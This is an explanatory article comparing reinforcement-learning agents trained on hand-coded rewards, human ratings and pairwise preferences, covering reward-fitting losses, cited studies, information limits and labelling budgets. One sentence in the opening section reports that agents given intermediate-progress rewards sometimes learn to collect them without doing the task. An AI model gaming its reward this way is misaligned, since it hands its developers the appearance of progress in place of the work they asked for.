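# Comparing agents trained on hand-coded rewards, rated videos and pairwise preferences

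## The three training signals and a study that used them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot body, and after every action it receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time, so its behavior depends on where the reward comes from. A programmer can write a formula for the reward. People can also rate short videos of the agent one at a time, or watch two and choose the better one, and in either case a second program infers a reward from their answers. Researchers who propose one of these methods usually test it against another, and which method does better can depend on what they held equal and how they measured the result.

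### Reward, return and policy

Half Cheetah is a standard test task in which an agent controls a flat, two-legged animal in a physics simulator. At every step, the agent receives 17 numbers that describe the body's posture and movement, and it outputs six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. The rule that turns the 17 numbers into the six is the agent's policy. In current work, the policy is a neural network, and training changes it.

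The reward for each step has two parts. Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah*, which documents a variant of the task that keeps them separate, lists a reward for running forward and a penalty for the effort of moving. The ordinary task combines them with weights of 1 and 0.1, so a step with a forward reward of 2 and an effort penalty of 3 scores 1 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. An episode (one attempt) lasts 1,000 steps by default, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, and falling over does not end it early.

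An agent that cared only about the next step would be short-sighted, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it for a sequence τ of H steps as

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h, a_h)$$

where $s_h$ is the state at step h, $a_h$ is the action and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Chance affects both the agent's actions and its surroundings, so the precise goal is the highest return on average.

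People judge videos of short clips, which papers call trajectory segments. A clip is much shorter than an episode and has its own return. For example, a clip of fifty steps with a reward of 1.7 per step has a return of 85 when γ is 1. A run is one complete training, from a random initial network to a finished agent. Two runs with identical settings can produce quite different agents.

### Three ways to supply the reward

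A hand-coded reward is a program that gives a number for any state and action, and the agent maximises its expected return under that program. A person writes the program before training, and it then scores four million steps without further human help. Writing it is the hard part. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that success is difficult to define and measure in many applications, and that a reward given only on success may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers then add rewards for intermediate progress, and some agents learn to collect those without doing the task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes the usual practice as informal trial and error, in which the designer adjusts the formula until the agent behaves acceptably. The input is therefore often several programs, plus a person's observations of the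 behaviour each one produces.

Rating data consists of clips, each labelled on a fixed scale. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) allows scales as coarse as "bad" and "good", while *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 to 10. The rater has to keep the same standard throughout. A run that counts as good in the first minute should still count as good in the thirtieth, when the agent has improved and the rater has got used to better runs. Kaufmann and colleagues see this as the main burden of judging clips one at a time, because the rater has no reference point.

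With pairwise preferences, each data point is two clips and a person's choice between them. The person doesn't need a rating scale, because they judge each clip against the other. But they have to watch two clips for every answer, and the answer doesn't show whether either clip was good. White and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that A is better than B but that both are bad, and who can record only the preference.

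In either of these conditions, a program fits a learned reward, $\hat{r}(s,a)$, to the labels, and the agent maximises its expected return under $\hat{r}$ rather than its ratings or its number of wins. A learned reward is necessary because people see so little of the training. In the user study by White and colleagues, someone who gave ratings at the average speed of 14 a minute for half an hour covered about 420 clips of 50 steps, or 21,000 steps in a run of four million. The learned reward has to supply rewards for the other steps, which make up about 99.5% of the run. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that, with preferences, the program fits the reward to predict people's choices between clips, while the agent uses it to learn behaviour, and this mismatch may lead to worse policies.

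Each agent in such a comparison is trained to maximise a different quantity: a programmer's formula, a reward fitted to human ratings, or a reward fitted to human choices. An agent can therefore do well by its own standard and badly by the others'. There may also be no correct quantity to judge them all against. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true reward function might not exist when the judgement rests on subjective and possibly inconsistent taste.

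### Three questions inside "which is better"

If agents trained on ratings run faster than agents trained on preferences, someone could read the result as evidence for three separate claims: that ratings carry more usable information, that the complete rating method works better, and that a team with a fixed budget should collect ratings. An experimenter has to hold different things equal to test each one.

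The usual argument that ratings carry more information than preferences is based on the number of bits in each label. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit. A rating on a five-class scale can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a person who rates both clips gives two such ratings. White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues both criticize preferences for carrying only a single bit. These figures are correct as upper limits, but they ignore noise. An experimenter may learn less from a fine scale that people use erratically than from a coarse choice that they make reliably.

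Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, compared scoring with choosing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each. Some people gave numbers, such as a stranger's age or the distance between two cities, and others only chose the larger of two. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into choices by comparing neighbouring answers. If people made comparisons by scoring each item first, the converted choices should have been about as accurate as the direct ones. They were less accurate in all seven tasks. For city distances, the error was 46% for converted choices and 17% for direct ones. For advertising taglines, where no true answer existed and "error" meant disagreement between people, the figures were 31% and 29%. Choosing was also faster in every task, though presumably this was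 partly because choosers answered once per pair and scorers once per item.

Their theory makes the trade-off explicit. Spread n judgements evenly over d items, and let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_o$ be the typical noise in one score and in one comparison. For scores, the best achievable worst-case squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons, the error lies between two multiples of $d\sigma_o^2/n$, which depend on how far apart the items can be relative to the noise. Extra judgements shrink both errors at the same rate, so the choice of format depends on how noisy people's judgements are in each. Shah and colleagues therefore advise collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers before choosing one.

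Later theory has not shown either ratings or preferences to be better in general. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study a simpler problem in which no decision affects later ones. Preferences have the better guarantee when ratings are extremely biased, but no provable advantage when ratings and preferences are equally biased and uncertain. Whitfill (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argues for ratings-like feedback on language models by proving that no algorithm can systematically recover the most preferred model from comparisons alone. This is because comparisons do not settle trade-offs, such as whether correcting a fact in one answer matters more than improving the style of another.

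A test of only the information in each kind of label would give comparable people the same clips, fix either the number of judgements or the time spent, and use the best available procedure to turn each kind of label into a reward. The last condition complicates the test because labels can't train an agent until they are turned into a reward, and a poor procedure can waste a good signal.

Kharyal and colleagues showed how much the procedure for fitting a reward to ratings matters. Eight people rated clips from one or both of two simulated robot tasks, with 100 ratings per task. Kharyal and colleagues then fitted rewards to these ratings using both White and colleagues' procedure and their own, R4. Agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher returns on both tasks (p < 0.006). The sample was small and Kharyal and colleagues were testing their own method, but both procedures used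 the same people, clips and ratings. Someone who had compared preferences with ratings using only the older procedure might have blamed the ratings for a weakness in the fitting.

In a comparison of complete methods, the fitting procedure, the choice of clips and the timing of requests can differ because they are all part of the method. The task, the algorithm that trains the agent, the number of simulated steps, the human effort and the final measure have to match, and each method should be tuned with similar care. In their simulations, Kharyal and colleagues tried R4's schedule for requesting labels on the rival methods, found that it made them perform worse, and let them keep their default schedules. This is fair when comparing methods, but it would be a flaw in a comparison of signals, because the rating and preference arms then differ in their schedules as well as their labels.

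A team with a fixed budget needs to compare the three signals at equal total cost, using a measure of success that matches what it wants the agent for. Total cost includes the programmer's days spent on a hand-coded reward, the raters' hours, computing and failed attempts. A hand-coded reward costs the team almost nothing for running, because the simulator already comes with a formula, but it may be the most expensive option for a trick nobody has formalised. The tool used to collect feedback also affects what the team gets for its money. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a user study of two tools for collecting preferences. With 21 minutes of feedback per tool, agents averaged 1,043 on the true reward with an interactive tool and 648 with a plain pairwise one.

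Common practice is a weak guide to choosing a training signal. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, developers of language models commonly train on rankings and often keep ratings only as supplementary data. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the best type of feedback may depend on the task, the user and the agent, and may change as the agent learns. A budget comparison on one task therefore may not hold for another.

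### The user study by White and colleagues

White and colleagues proposed learning from ratings as an alternative to learning from preferences, and tested both methods with 20 people who had no prior knowledge of the tasks. Seven people worked on Cheetah, seven on Swimmer (a jointed chain that pushes itself through fluid) and six on Hopper (a one-legged robot). Each person trained two agents on the same task, one with ratings and one with preferences, in random order. This lets an analyst compare the two methods within each person, which matters when some people are much better teachers than others.

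Before they began, participants watched sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour, and they could ask for a practice round. In the rating session, they saw one clip of 1 to 2 seconds at a time and put it in one of two classes. In the preference session, they saw two such clips and chose between them. Each session lasted 30 minutes and ended with a questionnaire, with a 10-minute break between sessions. The agent learned while the person answered, then kept training without them until it had taken four million steps, equal to 4,000 default episodes on Cheetah. The rating and preference arms both used the network designs and training settings that Christiano and colleagues had published in 2017 for learning from preferences.

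For Cheetah, the goal was to move right as fast as possible. This goal and the one for Swimmer matched those of the simulator's hand-coded rewards, so White and colleagues could score the finished agents with those rewards. For Hopper, they asked participants to teach a backflip, which the standard reward does not describe, to see whether people could teach a behaviour for which no reward was available. They ran the finished Hopper policies, recorded videos and judged the behaviour by eye.

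White and colleagues' main finding is that ratings performed "similarly to or better than" preferences on Cheetah and Swimmer. The averages on Cheetah were similar, and ratings produced fast early gains on both tasks. Hopper learned the backflip with both methods, and in the best videos White and colleagues thought the rating-trained agent came closer to what they had in mind. One author also trained agents on Cheetah and Swimmer as an expert, with a single run per method and task, and ratings performed better. Participants found ratings less demanding and felt more successful with them, but overall they did not favor either method.

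The study held the participants, labelling time and number of simulated steps equal, so it compares complete methods at equal labelling time better than it compares the signals themselves. People gave more ratings than preferences in their half hour, and the number of labels may explain the rating arm's results. Richer labels are an unlikely explanation, since a rating on the study's two-class scale carries at most one bit, the same as a choice between two clips. The two-class scale may have made ratings less effective. In a separate test on Cheetah, an author gave ratings on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each, and the agents did better with three to seven classes than with two.

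Chance is harder to rule out. Each participant produced one run per method, so an unusually bad agent could reflect a confused teacher or an unlucky training run. One of the seven rating runs on Cheetah finished below −10, while all the other Cheetah runs finished above zero, usually above 20. With so few runs, one such failure can lower the average considerably.

Cheetah's reward subtracts a penalty for effort, which is not part of the goal of moving "as fast as possible", so the score measures that goal closely but not exactly. The people who had invented one of the two methods judged the backflips, and viewers who did not know which method had produced each video might have judged them differently.

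White and colleagues also report no results for agents trained on the hand-coded reward, though they used it to grade agents on Cheetah and Swimmer. Their curves compare ratings with preferences but don't show how close either method came to the performance of an agent trained directly on that reward.

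## How ratings and preferences become a reward

The learned reward is a neural network that outputs a number for any state and action. A program adds up these numbers over each clip to get a predicted return, and a formula turns predicted returns into predictions of people's answers. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which measures how badly these predictions fit the real answers. Ratings and preferences need different formulas, so they have different losses.

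### From preferences to a reward

The usual formula for preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to clips. If $\hat{R}(A)$ and $\hat{R}(B)$ are the predicted returns of two clips, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is

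$$\hat{P}(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(A)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)} + e^{\hat{R}(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the two returns matters, just as the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The loss, called cross-entropy, adds up over all the pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\mu_A \log \hat{P}(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat{P}(B \succ A)\right]$$

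Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse. If the person called the clips equally good, both are ½. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

Suppose the network predicts a return of 3 for A and 2 for B. The formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the person chooses A, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss, and if they choose B, it adds 1.31. When the person chooses A, the program can reduce the loss by widening the gap between the two returns. With a gap of 2 instead of 1, the predicted chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Because the same network scores every clip, it can't just memorise a score for each one and has to find features of posture and movement that the chosen clips tend to share.

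People also make mistakes, even when one clip is clearly better. With a predicted gap of 10, a single mistake would add 10 to the loss, and the program might distort the reward to fit it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from one mistake to about 3.

### From ratings to a reward

A rating has no second clip to serve as a reference, so the program needs another way to decide which predicted returns count as "good". White and colleagues do this in three steps. First, they rescale the predicted returns of all the rated clips so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

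$$\tilde{R}(\sigma) = \frac{\hat{R}(\sigma) - \min \hat{R}}{\max \hat{R} - \min \hat{R}}$$

Next, they place boundaries between the classes. If a person rated six of ten clips "bad" and four "good", the program sorts the clips by predicted return and puts the boundary halfway between the sixth and the seventh. The model then puts as many clips in each class as the person did, though not necessarily the same clips. This accounts for some people rating more generously than others.

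Finally, they calculate the probability that the person puts a clip in class i, which lies between the boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$:

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde{R} - B_i)(\tilde{R} - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde{R} - B_j)(\tilde{R} - B_{j+1})}}$$

The experimenter sets k based on how consistent they expect the ratings to be. The loss is again cross-entropy, which is the sum over all clips of the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the person's actual rating.

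With two classes and one boundary B, most of this cancels out:

$$Q_{\text{good}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\tilde{R} - B)}}$$

If the boundary B is 0.55 and k is 10, a clip with a rescaled return of 0.8 has a 92% chance of being rated "good". The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, except that it compares the clip with a boundary instead of another clip. Participants in White and colleagues' user study used a two-class rating scale, so the formulas for the rating and preference arms were more similar than you would expect from the methods' names.

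### What the answers leave open

A preference between two clips doesn't show whether either was good. The Bradley-Terry formula can't show this either, because it uses only the differences between scores, and adding a constant to every score leaves those unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that a Bradley-Terry score is therefore fixed only up to a constant. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero.

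The missing constant is harmless on a task like Half Cheetah, where every episode has the same length, so each return changes by the same amount. It matters when the agent can end an episode early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. If the program learns a reward of +1 per step instead of −1, it predicts the same choices between clips of equal length, but the best policy is to never reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their robot tasks and penalising the agent for falling over instead.

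Ratings let a person call both clips bad, but the procedure that White and colleagues use discards much of this advantage. Adding a constant to every step's reward or doubling all the rewards doesn't change the result of their rescaling, so a "bad" clip need not have a negative return. The procedure does keep the position of the boundary between ratings, such as whether a person's "good" clips are the top tenth or the top half. If a person rates every clip "bad", the ratings don't distinguish between clips at all.

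Ratings also don't rank clips within the same class. Of two clips rated "good", one may be barely acceptable and the other superb. Once an agent's clips all belong in the top class, further ratings can't help it improve, but a person's comparisons between those clips still can.

Neither ratings nor preferences reliably show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who never makes mistakes prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing, so their preferences don't show whether the agent should gamble. Rating the outcomes "good", "neutral" and "bad" has the same problem. The Bradley-Terry model infers the difference in reward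 from how consistently people choose. If they choose A over B 73% of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and if they choose it 88% of the time, A's reward is 2 higher. This works only if people's errors follow the model's formula.

When people's choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward also depends on which clips they compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, fitting the model finds the closest match to people's choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Two experimenters could therefore ask the same person about different pairs and learn different rewards, even with unlimited answers. Pukdee and colleagues also show that learning is more efficient when the scores of compared items are further apart and when the comparisons connect the items well. If nobody compares early clips with late ones, the two groups are related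 only through the network's ability to generalise.

### Counting the information

The number of bits in an answer depends on how the person uses the scale. If they give answer i with probability $p_i$, the average information in an answer is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A two-class rating reaches its limit of 1 bit, and a five-class rating its limit of 2.32 bits, only when the person uses all the classes equally often. If 90% of clips are "bad" and 10% "good", a two-class rating carries about 0.47 bits. This split is realistic early in training, when the agent does little right. Kharyal and colleagues found that everyone who rated clips of Reacher, a simulated robot arm, used the classes very unevenly.

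A preference can also provide less than one bit of information. If the program can already predict a choice with 90% confidence, the answer adds 0.47 bits on average. Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid such questions by training several networks and asking about the pairs on which they disagreed most, though this made the agents worse on some tasks. Errors reduce the information further. If a person answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a choice provides at most about 0.71 bits.

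Ratings also imply an order between clips, which makes it easy to overcount them. Suppose someone rates 100 clips, half "good" and half "bad". Every good clip ranks above every bad one, so the ratings imply 50 × 50 = 2,500 ordered pairs. But all of these pairs follow from 100 answers with two options each, so they contain at most 100 bits, less than 2,500 separate preferences would. Preferences can be overcounted too. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 clips, but a perfectly consistent person who compared them all would provide only about 525 bits about the order, because a complete ranking contains no more than that.

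More bits don't guarantee a better agent either. White and colleagues tested different numbers of rating classes with simulated raters on two robot tasks, with ten runs for each setting. On Walker, a two-legged robot, more classes gave better results, and agents trained on five or six classes beat agents trained on preferences. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, agents trained on two or three classes also beat the preference agents, but adding more classes made the rating agents worse. White and colleagues suspect the cause was the evenly spaced class boundaries they chose for the simulated rater.

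### When richer labels did worse

A 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues shows how much the loss can matter. They compared two kinds of simulated answer, both based on the task's hand-coded reward. The first identified which of two clips had the higher total reward. The second gave the exact total for a clip, like a perfect rating on an infinitely fine scale. They trained the network to predict these exact totals with squared error as the loss.

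On the simulated robot tasks, with 700 answers and five runs per condition, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting totals. Anyone who knows the totals of two clips also knows which is higher, so the totals contained all the information that comparing those clips would have given. The disadvantage must therefore have come from how the program used the totals. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause was that the scale of the rewards varied a lot, which made the totals hard to predict. Comparisons smooth out this variation.

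For Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues had clipped the rewards so that the network effectively had to predict only their sign, which removed the problem of scale. With 5,500 answers and three runs per condition, comparisons and totals gave clearly different results on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

Later rating methods avoid predicting raw totals. White and colleagues divide a rescaled return into classes, and Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the classes.

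### The same ratings with another loss

R4, the method by Kharyal and colleagues, doesn't need class boundaries. At each training step, the program draws one clip from every rating class, predicts their returns and ranks them. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\text{rank}_i - \text{rating}_i\right)^2$$

For example, suppose three clips are rated 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good), and their predicted returns are 40, 55 and 50. Their ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The loss drops to zero if the good clip's prediction rises above 55, whether to 56 or 900. Ordinary ranks jump when two clips swap places, which gives the program no direction for adjusting the network, so R4 uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly.

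This loss treats ratings much more like preferences, because the network learns from the comparisons that the ratings imply. With a two-class scale, each step takes one good clip and one bad clip and trains the network to rank the good one higher.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that the true reward always minimises R4's loss, but may not minimise the older loss by White and colleagues. They argue that the older loss pushes the clips in a class towards particular values, such as the middle of the class. If the true reward puts them slightly above the middle, a different reward will have a lower loss. That description is not quite right for a two-class scale, where the simplified formula gives the lowest loss when every good clip is at 1 and every bad clip is at 0. But the conclusion still holds, because a true reward that distinguishes between good clips does not put them all at 1.

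The proof assumes that a fixed reward function determines the true returns, that the ratings divide those returns into classes without error, that the network can represent the true reward, and that the ranking is exact. Kharyal and colleagues relax the last assumption to allow small ranking errors. The assumption of error-free ratings is much harder to accept for human raters. When people rated clips of Reacher, Kharyal and colleagues found that clips with different ratings overlapped substantially in true return.

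If all the assumptions hold, the proof shows that R4's solutions are exactly the rewards that rank every clip in a higher class above every clip in a lower one. This does not guarantee that R4 finds the true reward. In the gambling example, prizes of 9 and 11 both satisfy the condition but lead to opposite decisions.

The cleanest evidence comes from three simulated tasks in which only the loss changed. Kharyal and colleagues had a simulated rater sort stored episodes into four or six classes by return. They trained rewards on the same ratings with each loss, then trained five agents per loss. On Reacher, agents finished at −19.9 with R4 and −39.1 with the older loss (p = 0.04). On Half Cheetah, the averages were 3,638 with R4 and 1,746 with the older loss, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07) because the runs varied so much. R4 agents did learn significantly faster on Half Cheetah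 and on the third task, balancing a double pendulum.

A second set of experiments collected simulated feedback during training and added three preference methods. PEBBLE reuses the agent's old experience with recalculated rewards, SURF creates extra training examples from existing ones, and QPA selects clips close to the agent's current behaviour for feedback. The table gives the average final return on the hand-coded reward over five runs, as reported by Kharyal and colleagues.

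| Task | Ratings, R4 | Ratings, older loss | Preferences, PEBBLE | Preferences, SURF | Preferences, QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

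On Cheetah, ratings appeared far worse than preferences with the older loss and far better with R4. The loss mattered less on Quadruped, where Kharyal and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rating methods, and both beat all three preference methods.

The significance tests are less convincing than the averages. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rival methods on three of the six tasks, but their p-values for all four comparisons fall below their threshold of 0.0125 only on Humanoid. For final returns, they seem to have counted several results from each run as separate observations. They report p = 0.005 for the difference between 737 and 627 on Walker, but with five independent results per method and the same spread, p would be about 0.4.

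R4 also differed from its rivals in its rating schedule and choice of clips, not just its loss. It requested more ratings early in training and fewer later. It took a third of its clips from the 30% of recent episodes with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%, and half the time it showed the stretch with the highest predicted return instead of a random one. Kharyal and colleagues tested whether these two changes explained the results by removing them on three tasks. With both removed, R4 did about as well on two of the three. Keeping just one was enough to maintain its performance, and using both brought small but consistent gains. R4's advantage over the older loss therefore probably does not come mainly from the schedule or the choice of clips.

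The rating scale also changed during these experiments, and the test did not cover that change. On the walking task, the simulated rater started with 16 classes and later merged them into 10. A rating on a 16-class scale can carry up to 4 bits of information, but few people could use such a scale reliably.

Any experiment that trains agents to compare ratings and preferences also compares the losses used to fit those labels. An experimenter can measure how much the loss matters by fitting each kind of label with several losses, as Kharyal and colleagues did for ratings.

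### How people choose between clips

The Bradley-Terry formula for clips also assumes that people compare the rewards collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also pay attention to where a clip starts and ends. One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall, and in the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because the car hasn't hit the wall yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

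Their alternative is based on regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{return of the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $V^*$ is the highest return that an agent could still get from a given state. Suppose an agent loses one point per step and starts five steps from the goal, so that $V^*$ is −5. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 points and leave three more to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from the goal cost the same 2 points but leave seven to go, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The usual model treats the two clips as equal because both have a return of −2. The regret model gives the first a 98% chance of winning.

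Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The participants learned the rewards as sums of money. The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for people's actual choices, so the regret model was better but still left much unexplained. It also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few preferences to learn from, though both models reached near-optimal performance with large sets.

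Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of preferences specifically to improve the return model's results, and without them the model performed worse than an agent that moved at random. But the regret model is harder to use. The program has to estimate the best behaviour under a reward that it is still learning, and the model assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues tested it with people on a small grid with known rewards. Good behaviour is easier to estimate and recognise there than it would be for a running robot.

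If people judge clips by regret, the preference arm in an ordinary comparison uses the wrong model of how people produce its labels. The rating arm may have the same weakness, because White et al. and Kharyal et al. also assume that people judge clips by their returns.

Another approach is to influence people so that their answers fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, revised in 2026) tested this on a similar delivery task. In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's return, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither, with about 40 people in each group. Both kinds of information moved people's choices towards the matching model (p < 0.01), even though the instructions didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. This would be impossible in most real projects, because calculating either number requires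 knowing the true reward.

In the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead trained ten people to judge by return and ten to judge by regret, with another ten as a control group. Both kinds of training moved people's choices in the intended direction, but only the regret training produced better learned rewards. When other participants learned a rule on the delivery task and then judged clips from a different task, only the return training carried over. Those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and the researchers suspect that fatigue was the reason. Changing just the wording of the question also shifted people's choices, but the effect was significant for only some models and settings.

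In these experiments, the instructions people receive affect their labels, and therefore the reward. Two studies can show people the same pairs of clips and collect different preferences because one asks which behaviour is better and the other asks which path the person would prefer. If an experimenter carefully explains "good" to the people rating videos but asks the people comparing clips a single vague question, the experiment tests the effect of the instructions as well as the type of label.

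### Turning preferences into good and bad labels

One apparent way to keep the people and clips the same is to collect a single set of judgments and convert it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for training language models, learns from separate answers marked "desirable" or "undesirable" instead of from pairs. An experimenter with preference data can mark every chosen answer as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, train one model on these labels with KTO, and train another on the original pairs.

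KTO does not fit a separate reward network. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it uses the model's own probabilities to define a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The value r is positive if the model in training, π, is more likely to give answer y to prompt x than an earlier reference model was. KTO compares r with a reference point $z_0$. The loss falls when r rises above $z_0$ for desirable answers or drops below it for undesirable ones, and the experimenter can give the two groups different weights. The reference point works much like the boundary between "bad" and "good" in the two-class formula by White and colleagues.

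According to *SLIME* (2026), KTO has matched or exceeded methods that learn from pairs, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). This suggests that separate labels can be enough to train a good model. But a comparison that converts pairs into separate labels would not be a fair test of ratings against preferences, because nobody gave those labels as ratings.

Suppose a person prefers a sprint to a jog in one pair and a stumble to a fall in another. Converting each preference into a "good" label for the preferred clip and a "bad" label for the other marks the jog as bad and the stumble as good, although a person rating the clips would probably do the opposite. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this error because it is fitted only to the comparisons people made. The conversion also turns n choices into 2n labels without adding information, since the second label in each pair follows from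 the first.

A theorem in *KTO* (2024) shows why a better rule for converting the pairs would not solve the problem. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged but changes how KTO's formula values those answers. Preferences therefore can't determine the threshold between good and bad answers, so any conversion rule has to set it arbitrarily.

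The loss also changes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a program that sorts items into two classes, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no answers. The variant gives less weight to examples on which the program is already confident and can treat the two classes differently. If KTO did better than DPO on converted data, that would show that KTO's loss can make good use of split pairs, but not that people's ratings are as useful as their preferences.

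Converting ratings into preferences is safer than the reverse. If a person rates one clip "good" and another "bad", their answers imply a preference for the first. An experimenter can therefore train both arms with the same Bradley-Terry loss, using these implied pairs for one and real preferences over the same clips for the other. The conversion still puts ratings at some disadvantage, because it discards where the person drew the line between good and bad and produces no pairs from clips with the same rating. It can also give ratings too much weight if the program treats 2,500 implied pairs as 2,500 independent answers. An experimenter could limit both problems by also fitting the ratings with a loss designed for them and checking whether the two results agree.

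## Giving each method an equal budget

An experimenter has to decide whether to give every method the same number of labels, clips, minutes of human work, dollars, hours of design, tuning attempts or hours of computing. Equalizing one of these can leave others unequal. A preference takes longer than a rating but covers two clips, and a hand-coded reward needs no labels but takes up a programmer's time.

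### Labels, clips and minutes

In the user study by White and colleagues, people gave an average of 14.03 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute. A rating therefore took about 4.3 seconds and a preference about 6.9, but each preference covered two clips, so it took less time per clip, about 3.4 seconds. The table shows what each arm would get at these speeds, given a fixed number of minutes, labels or clips.

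| Fixed budget | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 421 labels, 421 clips | 261 labels, 522 clips |
| 261 labels | 261 clips, 19 minutes | 522 clips, 30 minutes |
| 522 clips | 522 labels, 37 minutes | 261 labels, 30 minutes |

White and colleagues gave both arms the same amount of time, and the rating arm produced 61% more labels. If they had stopped both arms at 261 labels, the raters would have finished 11 minutes early and seen half as many clips as the preference arm. If they had shown both arms the same number of clips, the rating arm would have produced twice as many labels but taken 24% more time.

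The clip counts assume that every preference compares two new clips. If a program instead paired each new clip with one the person had already seen, 261 preferences would need only 262 clips. People might also answer faster, because they would already know one of the two clips.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. On Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, so preferences were no longer faster per clip. White and colleagues attribute this to pairs of clips that looked very similar. Comparisons could become even slower during training if the agent settles into one way of running and its clips become harder to tell apart.

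Labelling speeds from one study may not hold in another. Both Christiano and colleagues and White and colleagues used clips of 1 to 2 seconds. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took an average of 3 to 5 seconds to compare two clips, about as long as White and colleagues' participants took to rate one. The contractors compared hundreds or thousands of pairs, and they could answer with the arrow keys and mark a pair as a tie or as impossible to judge. White and colleagues' participants were new to the tasks and had half an hour. Experimenters who need to convert minutes into labels should measure labelling speeds in a pilot with their own raters and tool.

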